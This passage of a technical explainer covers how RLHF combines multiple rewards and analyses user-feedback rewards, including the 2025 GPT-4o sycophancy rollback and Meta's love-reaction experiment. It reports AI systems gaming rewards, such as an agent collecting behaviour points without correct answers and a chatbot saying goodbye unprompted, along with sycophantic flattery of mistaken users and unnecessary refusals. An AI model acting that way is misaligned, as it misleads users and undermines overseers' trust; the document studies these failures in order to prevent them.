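| D | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.55 | 4.4 |

D is a poor choice whatever the developer's priorities, because B is better on both qualities. The other three form the trade-off frontier, the set of options where switching to any other option can't improve one quality without worsening the other.

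B is on the frontier, but no weighted sum of the two scores will select it. To beat A, B needs a safety weight above 0.5, and to beat C, it needs one below 0.43. On a graph of the two scores, the straight line from A to C passes through a safety score of 5.5 at B's level of helpfulness, and B lies below it. A weighted sum never selects an option that lies below the line between two others.

B may still be the best choice, because it is the most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 5 and has the highest product of scores. This is the argument for rules such as the log-sigmoid transformation.

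The weighted sum is easier to defend if only averages matter. A policy that gives A and C half the time each averages 6 for helpfulness and 5.5 for safety, which is better than always giving B. But half of its answers have a safety score of 2, and the average doesn't help the people who receive them.

If the starting model is equally likely to give A, B or C, a policy trained with a KL penalty will still sometimes give B, but B will never be its most likely answer. In best-of-n sampling, B is chosen only if the n answers include B and nothing that scores higher. With a safety weight of 0.3, that happens about 19% of the time when n is 4 and about 0.15% when n is 16.

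### Rewarding one quality only if another is present

A developer who cares more about one quality can make the other reward conditional on it. Liu and colleagues compared this with changing the reward weights in a maths experiment. DeepSeek-R1-7B earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

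GRPO's normalisation may explain part of this. If every answer to a problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. The NVIDIA runs used dynamic sampling, which discards some uninformative groups, so the effect may have been smaller there than in plain GRPO. GDPO applies the weights after standardising each reward, so they don't cancel in this way.

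The team then gave the length point only to correct answers.

| Answer | Total with separate rewards | Total with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer no longer gets as much reward as a long correct one. The next table shows the results on AIME, where the untrained model was 55.4% accurate and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of answers.

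| Algorithm | Accuracy: separate | Accuracy: conditioned | Over limit: separate | Over limit: conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the condition, the model was more accurate after training than before, and most of its answers were still short. However, more answers exceeded the length limit, as expected from the reward table, because a wrong answer now gets the same reward whether it is long or short.

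The accuracy gain is somewhat uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems, and on four other benchmarks the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With GRPO, accuracy fell by about a point on three of those four and stayed level on the other. The condition did make the effect of the weights more predictable, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

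Verma reached a similar solution after his search agent learned to exploit a weighted sum. Its training score rose to about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent could collect points for good search behaviour without answering correctly. His replacement was

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · b

where F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and b is the total of the behavioural rewards and penalties. The multiplier on b is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

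The advantage of a smooth multiplier over a strict pass-or-fail condition is that it gives partial credit, which lets training distinguish a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one. Verma argues that the smooth multiplier is better because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward. In his comparison, training without the multiplier gave worse results but didn't collapse.

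The formula also cancels penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that searches 20 times and fails isn't penalized for the searches. If b falls below −1.37, a perfect answer scores lower than a completely wrong one. A developer who uses this rule should limit the total penalty.

A conditional reward has little effect when few answers meet its condition. If each of a policy's answers has a 1% chance of being correct and it writes 16 per problem, about 85% of groups contain no correct answer, so the conditional reward gives no signal for them. Verma recommends first training on example answers, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

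The reliability of a conditional reward also depends on the signal that triggers it. If a learned reward model decides whether the second reward applies, an answer that it wrongly scores highly gets both rewards. An exact check is a safer condition, and the preference reward can then apply only to answers that pass.

### Switching models and vetoing answers

For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each giving scores from 0 to 1. It used only one of the two scores as the reward for each answer. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The table applies this rule to three invented answers to an untagged prompt.

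| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Useful, just above it | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmless but useless | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rule keeps helpfulness from compensating for a very low safety score, but a tiny change in the safety score can change the reward enormously. The answer that fails the safety test also still gets a higher reward than the harmless one, because the rule compares one model's safety score directly with another model's helpfulness score. On tagged prompts, the rule ignores helpfulness, so it can't distinguish a useful safe answer from an unnecessary refusal with the same safety score.

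The threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set. Of the answers that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe. The tags on risky prompts provided some protection against the misses.

A more recent rule fixes the ordering problem by vetoing unsafe answers when the algorithm computes advantages. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with simulated dementia patients. A language-model judge checked each conversation for serious violations, such as endorsing something dangerous. Any conversation with a violation got a fixed negative advantage, −λ, however well it did otherwise, while the rest kept their normal advantages.

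| Method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with violations |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Rank-based rewards and turn-by-turn feedback | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| The same with the veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto more than halved violations in both comparisons. It slightly reduced care quality when added to GDPO but not when added to the better reward design, so a hard safety rule doesn't always make a model less useful. However, the evaluation had only 200 scenarios, so the difference between 2.8% and 2.1% means little.

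Song and colleagues state that every violating conversation gets a lower advantage than every clean one in its group. This is guaranteed only if λ is above 5, because the normal advantage is the sum of five scores that can each be as low as −1. A veto also doesn't distinguish between conversations when every one in a group has a violation, since they all receive the same penalty. And like Meta's threshold, it can act only on violations the judge detects.

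### Limiting average harm

A constraint lets a developer state how much harm is acceptable and have the algorithm find the weight. Dai and colleagues did this with two separately trained models. The reward model learned from helpfulness comparisons. The cost model learned from comparisons of harmfulness and from labels that marked each answer as safe or unsafe:

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s · C(answer))

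Here C is the cost, s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and the sum covers both answers in the pair. The labels set a zero point for the cost, which comparisons alone can't do, so a positive cost means the model classifies the answer as unsafe.

Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The policy's combined objective is

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

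where R is the helpfulness reward and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of harm. After each step, the algorithm updates the price:

new λ = λ · exp(α · λ · (average cost − threshold))

In the third round of training, the multiplier λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the cost threshold was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1. The typical answer is safe, but the average is 2 above the threshold. λ is then multiplied by exp(0.04 × 1 × 2) = 1.083, which raises cost's share of the weight from 50% to 52%. If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would double in seven updates. If the average cost were −5 instead, λ would fall to 0.923, and training would put more weight on helpfulness.

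The multiplier λ can rise slowly after a long safe period. When λ is 0.1, an average cost 2 above the threshold raises it by only 0.8% per update, compared with 8.3% when λ is 1.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose, enough to imply that people would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89% of the time. But the multiplier wasn't the only cause of these gains, because each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had used to try to provoke unsafe answers.

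A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the adjustable multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. A finer search might have narrowed the gap, since they tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

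The main weakness is that the constraint applies to the average. Suppose a policy can choose among answers A, B and C from the earlier example and must have an average safety score of at least 5. Its most helpful option is to give A 57% of the time and C 43% of the time, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness, compared with 6 for B. This policy satisfies the constraint even though more than half of its answers have a safety score of 2. The Lagrangian method can't favour B over both A and C either, because at any given moment it is still a weighted sum.

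Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to be safe and adopted the average because that goal was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Later methods address this in different ways:

- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each prompt and answer, so an answer is safe only if its own cost is zero or less.
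- HC-RLHF requires the safety limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes both, and proposes leaving the model's weights unchanged and applying the trade-off while it generates an answer.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

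Limiting the cost of each answer matches most people's idea of safety better than limiting the average cost. It also makes errors in the cost model matter more, because one wrongly positive cost rules out a good answer.

### Stopping a reward before it becomes misleading

Constraints can also deal with systematic error. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) assume in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that each reward tracks quality only up to a certain value, which they call its proxy point. They aim to bring each reward to that value and keep it there.

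They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a human reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. The method has three steps:

1. Train on each reward alone and record how a separate measure of quality changes as the reward rises.
2. Fit a surface to the results and find the combination of reward values with the highest quality.
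3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while each reward meets its target.

The second step matters because the rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. The best combination therefore differed from the two proxy points found separately, and using it gave better results.

In the most successful version, each reward has a weight between −1 and 1. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above, and can turn negative to push the reward back down. A version that only required each reward to reach at least its target did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent reward kept rising past the useful point. Both versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the team used ten runs to find good weights for PPO, as many as it used to find the targets.

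Setting the method's targets 10% too high or too low reduced quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to adjust the targets within a single run, but it still required repeated measurements of true quality.

The main objection to capping is that the developer must measure true quality often enough to find the targets. A developer who can do that may find it simpler to stop training when quality peaks or to use the measurements to improve the reward models. Capping is most useful when the rewards peak at different times, because no single stopping point suits them all. In this experiment, "true quality" was an average of automatic measures, so it is uncertain whether people would have preferred the resulting conversations.

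*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method as a baseline with a reward model based on a language model. It used only one reward, so it didn't test how the method handles conflicting signals.

Adjustable weights may have a further advantage, both in this method and in Dai and colleagues' method. Moskovitz and colleagues note that even if a developer knew the best final weights, training with them fixed from the start might not produce the best policy. This may be one reason an adjustable multiplier can beat a fixed weight, even though both optimise a weighted sum.

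### Merging separately trained policies

Instead of combining the rewards, a developer can train one policy on each and average the policies' parameters. *Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced this approach for language models and other systems. With θ₁ and θ₂ as the parameters of a helpfulness policy and a safety policy, the merged policy has parameters

θ = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂

The developer can try many values of λ after training, whereas a weighted sum of rewards requires a new training run for each trade-off. This is useful when different users want different trade-offs or when nobody has agreed on one.

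Averaging two networks' parameters can produce a network that behaves differently from the average of the two. For example, a network that outputs the product of its two parameters gives 1 when both are 1 and also when both are −1. Averaging those two sets of parameters gives 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0. Policies trained briefly from the same starting model are less likely to have parameters this far apart, but the risk grows as they diverge.

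Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, warn that merging very different policies can give poor results on every objective. Their method merges the policies every m steps and restarts each one from the merged version. Merging only at the end gives rewarded soups, while merging after every step is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the rewards. For example, with two rewards and shared parameters θ, one step on each reward gives θ − ηg₁ and θ − ηg₂, where η is the learning rate and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses. Their average, θ − η(g₁ + g₂)/2, is exactly one step on the average loss.

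Ghari and colleagues report that occasional merging gave better results than either extreme in tests on designing molecules, generating DNA sequences and summarising text. The support for this advantage is experimental, and their theory doesn't explain it. Their theorem limits how far the merged policy can fall short of the best one, but the limit is tightest when m is 1, which is ordinary training on a weighted sum. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, which isn't true for language models.

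Training a separate policy on each reward also stops the rewards from limiting each other. A policy trained only on helpfulness gets no penalty for dangerous answers, and one trained only on safety can learn to refuse everything. Merging must then produce a good compromise from two policies that may each have exploited their own reward. It is therefore a poor way to correct systematic errors in the signals, though it can be a practical way to offer a choice between reliable ones.

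### Who sets the threshold

Conditions and constraints still require someone to decide what level of safety is enough, but this is often easier than deciding how much weight to give safety.

Dai and colleagues set their cost threshold at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Because the cost model learned from safe and unsafe labels, a cost of 0 corresponds to an estimated 50% chance that an annotator would call the answer harmful, and −3 to about 5%.

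The researchers also chose the 14 categories that defined "harmful", and called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. These included violence and child abuse, but also controversial topics and politics. A developer who wanted a model to discuss politics openly would need different labels, which would move the cost model's zero point.

The annotators had limited influence over these definitions. About 200 people applied, and 70 qualified by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The researchers also checked a sample of every batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it. These checks make the labels more consistent, but also make them largely reflect the researchers' standards instead of an independent public view of harm.

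Meta's threshold for *Llama 2* involved a different tradeoff, between missing unsafe answers and flagging safe ones. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also flagged more safe ones. The right balance depends on the product, so a chatbot for children and a tool for security researchers could reasonably use different thresholds with the same safety model.

A developer should choose the threshold on labelled answers, record the resulting error rates, and recheck them as the policy changes. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, after the policy had changed and the researchers had added harder prompts. A threshold that separates safe from unsafe answers well at the start of training may therefore be much less reliable by the end.

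## User feedback as a second reward and the GPT-4o rollback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks give a deployed chatbot a second reward signal without paying annotators, and they come from users judging answers to their own questions. They also contributed to the best-documented failure of a second reward in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have corrected them.

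### The update and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

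The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change included the click reward, which was added to reward signals that already covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

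OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It published no weights and no ablations, which are training runs that leave out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. It also didn't say what the primary reward signal was, though a reward model trained on preference pairs is a reasonable guess.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report more firmly that the teams examining the update found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They also report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, so some of the problem predates the April update. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,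 describes clicks as a normal part of how the company trains models, so the new reward may have extended an existing practice.

Memory may plausibly have contributed too. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with a user profile placed directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. The test involved no retraining, so personal context can increase sycophancy without any change in the reward.

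### How a useful signal can reverse a ranking

A click reward can favor the better answer on most prompts and still cause this failure. Suppose that on nine prompts in ten, the better of two answers scores 1.5 higher on the main reward model and 0.8 higher on the click reward. On the tenth, the user believes something false. The main reward model scores a correction 0.5 higher than an answer that agrees with the user, but the click reward scores the correction 0.8 lower.

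If the click reward has weight w, the correction's total lead is 0.5 − 0.8w, which is negative when w is above 0.625. The table shows the resulting policy if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty strength is 0.5.

| Weight on clicks | Better answer, ordinary prompts | Correction, mistaken users | Better answer, all prompts | Answer with the higher click reward, all prompts |
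|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 73% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| 1 | 99% | 35% | 93% | 96% |

At a weight of 1, the policy corrects mistaken users less than half as often as it would without the click reward. But click counts would improve, and a test of general quality would show no change because a small gain on ordinary prompts offsets the loss.

Several small changes can have the same effect. If three changes each take 0.2 off the correction's lead of 0.5, any one alone leaves the correction ahead by 0.3, but all three put it behind by 0.1. Changes that looked harmless individually could have caused trouble together in this way, though OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it.

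*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that, for a given prompt, training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than its corrections. When the KL penalty β is large, the condition simplifies to agreeing answers having a higher average reward. The size of the increase also depends on how often the starting model already agrees. If it agreed with mistaken users 5% of the time instead of 50%, a weight of 1 on clicks would raise the rate to only about 9%.

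The paper also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. This happened without a click reward, so a developer can't assume that the main reward model will limit sycophancy.

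Users may also favour agreement most when the stakes are high. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 points for high-stakes ones. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, the lead fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones. Choosing between two answers is different from clicking a feedback button on one, but the Chatbot Arena result is a reason to check high-stakes prompts separately.

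### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the new version because users had responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

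Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates in A/B testing. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and used over-the-top language to validate users.

The A/B test was a poor check on the click reward because it measured much the same thing. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Testing with new users can show whether the policy has exploited errors in a model that predicts clicks, but it can't reveal a bias that the users share.

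### Meta's experiment with different weights

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for Meta's chatbot, that differ only in the weight on user feedback. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The feedback signal was the "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer. The researchers chose it partly because it predicted slightly better than a thumbs-up whether new users would still be active in their second week.

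Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a love reaction, so the team built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share with a reaction to 10%. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer would get one. They combined this love reward with a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model trained on preference pairs, using a different set of prompts for each reward. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

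| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

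The aggressive version's 28% increase means about 1,280 love reactions per million prompts instead of 1,000, with a 95% interval of 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval is 0.7% to 19%, so its gain could be very small.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The drops of 0.07 for the moderate version and 0.25 for the aggressive version are easier to interpret as Bradley–Terry gaps. If the reward model is well calibrated, annotators would prefer a baseline answer about 52% of the time to one that scores 0.07 lower, and about 56% of the time to one that scores 0.25 lower.

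Helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version, even though the team never lowered the weight itself. Han and colleagues similarly explain the loss by saying that, with a fixed amount of optimisation, more effort on love leaves less for the other goals. This is the closest published parallel to OpenAI's statement that new signals weakened the primary one.

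Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to hack the reward by saying goodbye unprompted, and in one conversation it did so repeatedly while the user typed gibberish.

The lower weight made reward hacking less conspicuous but did not remove it. The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But about 60% of the rise in "bye" had already appeared at the moderate weight, and both versions trained on love asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

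The love reward was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. Violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

Han and colleagues suggest giving the love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this. A developer would also have to set the threshold for a high score separately for each prompt.

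The love model was much better at predicting love reactions than it was as a training target. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in love reactions during A/B tests. None of those versions had been trained directly on love reactions, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the score behaves once a policy is trained to raise it.

### What clicks leave out

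A user's click rates a single answer, whereas a preference-trained reward model learns from pairs of answers. This difference seems to matter little. Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs, kept one answer from each, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

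Missing clicks are a bigger problem, because most good answers don't get a click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties with learning from clicks, copies and skips: there are no definite negative examples, and some answers attract more feedback than others for reasons unrelated to quality.

Suppose 3% of satisfied users click after an answer that ends the conversation, but only 1% click after a clarifying question. A model trained to predict clicks would score the first answer about 1.1 log odds higher, even if the two were equally good. Differences in click rates between prompts do less harm. If people click more often in casual chat than when programming, all answers to a casual prompt get the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO compares them.

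Wang and colleagues correct for both difficulties by sorting the training examples into four hidden groups. They report more accurate reward models and better policies. But correcting for who clicks can't remove sycophancy if users sincerely like flattery.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar biases in Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so models trained on these clicks favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The models could also base their scores on the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood instead of the latest answer.

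The thumbs-up model agreed closely with the team's preference reward model about which chatbot versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided that click models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and they use these models only to help rank sampled answers when choosing examples for the chatbot to imitate. This is more cautious than Han and colleagues' approach of keeping the weight low, and it is sensible given the biases Nie and colleagues found. But they don't report a comparison between training with and without a click reward, so they don't show how much harm a small weight would do.

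User feedback can still contain a lot of information about quality. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from real chatbot conversations and trained a reward model on them without any preference pairs. The model matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and feedback from more users improved it. But the earlier calculation shows that good overall performance can't rule out a reversal on the few prompts where the user is wrong.

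### Checks before deployment

A developer should vary the weight on the new signal while keeping everything else fixed, and should include a run with the weight at zero. More than two settings are useful because side effects can grow at a different rate from the gain, as they did across Han and colleagues' three versions. If an update combines several changes, the developer should also start from the full combination and remove one change at a time. In the example with three changes, testing each one alone would have missed the problem. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also treats attributing a gain to a particular change as part of validating it.

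Each signal also needs to be recorded separately during training, because the total can rise while an important part of it falls, as accuracy did in the maths runs that led to AMRP. Averages alone may not reveal which behaviour a signal is encouraging, so comparing individual outputs can be more informative. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, and ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of the goblin mentions but only 2.5% of the answers. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without these words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets.

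That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. So a developer who applies a click reward only to casual conversations, for example, should also check other conversations for side effects.

A developer can use the same kind of comparison to detect a risk of sycophancy before training starts. The developer collects pairs of answers to mistaken users, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and scores both with each reward. The ranking flips when the weight on the click reward equals the correction's lead on the main reward model divided by its deficit on the click reward. In the example, that weight was 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

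Nie and colleagues check whether the preference reward model's results differ between user prompts and internal prompts. The model preferred their twelfth version's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. One measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. They now try to keep the reward model's win rates below 65%. The difference between the two sets was a useful warning, but the 65% limit rests largely on one failure among eight public releases. Engagement, their final test, would also have been the wrong test for GPT-4o, because users came back more often to the sycophantic version.

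The remaining check is an evaluation that measures something neither signal does. For a click reward, that could be a set of questions where the user is known to be wrong, scored on whether the model corrects them. The set should also include users who are right, so that a model can't pass by contradicting everyone. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. That August, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that sycophancy in early tests with real users was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paid users.

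A developer could turn such a test into another reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the earlier example, with a weight of 1 on clicks, that penalty is 0.3. It would return the correction rate to the starting model's 50%, well below the 73% that the main reward model achieves alone. The penalty also needs an automatic detector of agreement, which the policy can learn to fool, so the developer would have to keep a separate set of questions and judges out of training.
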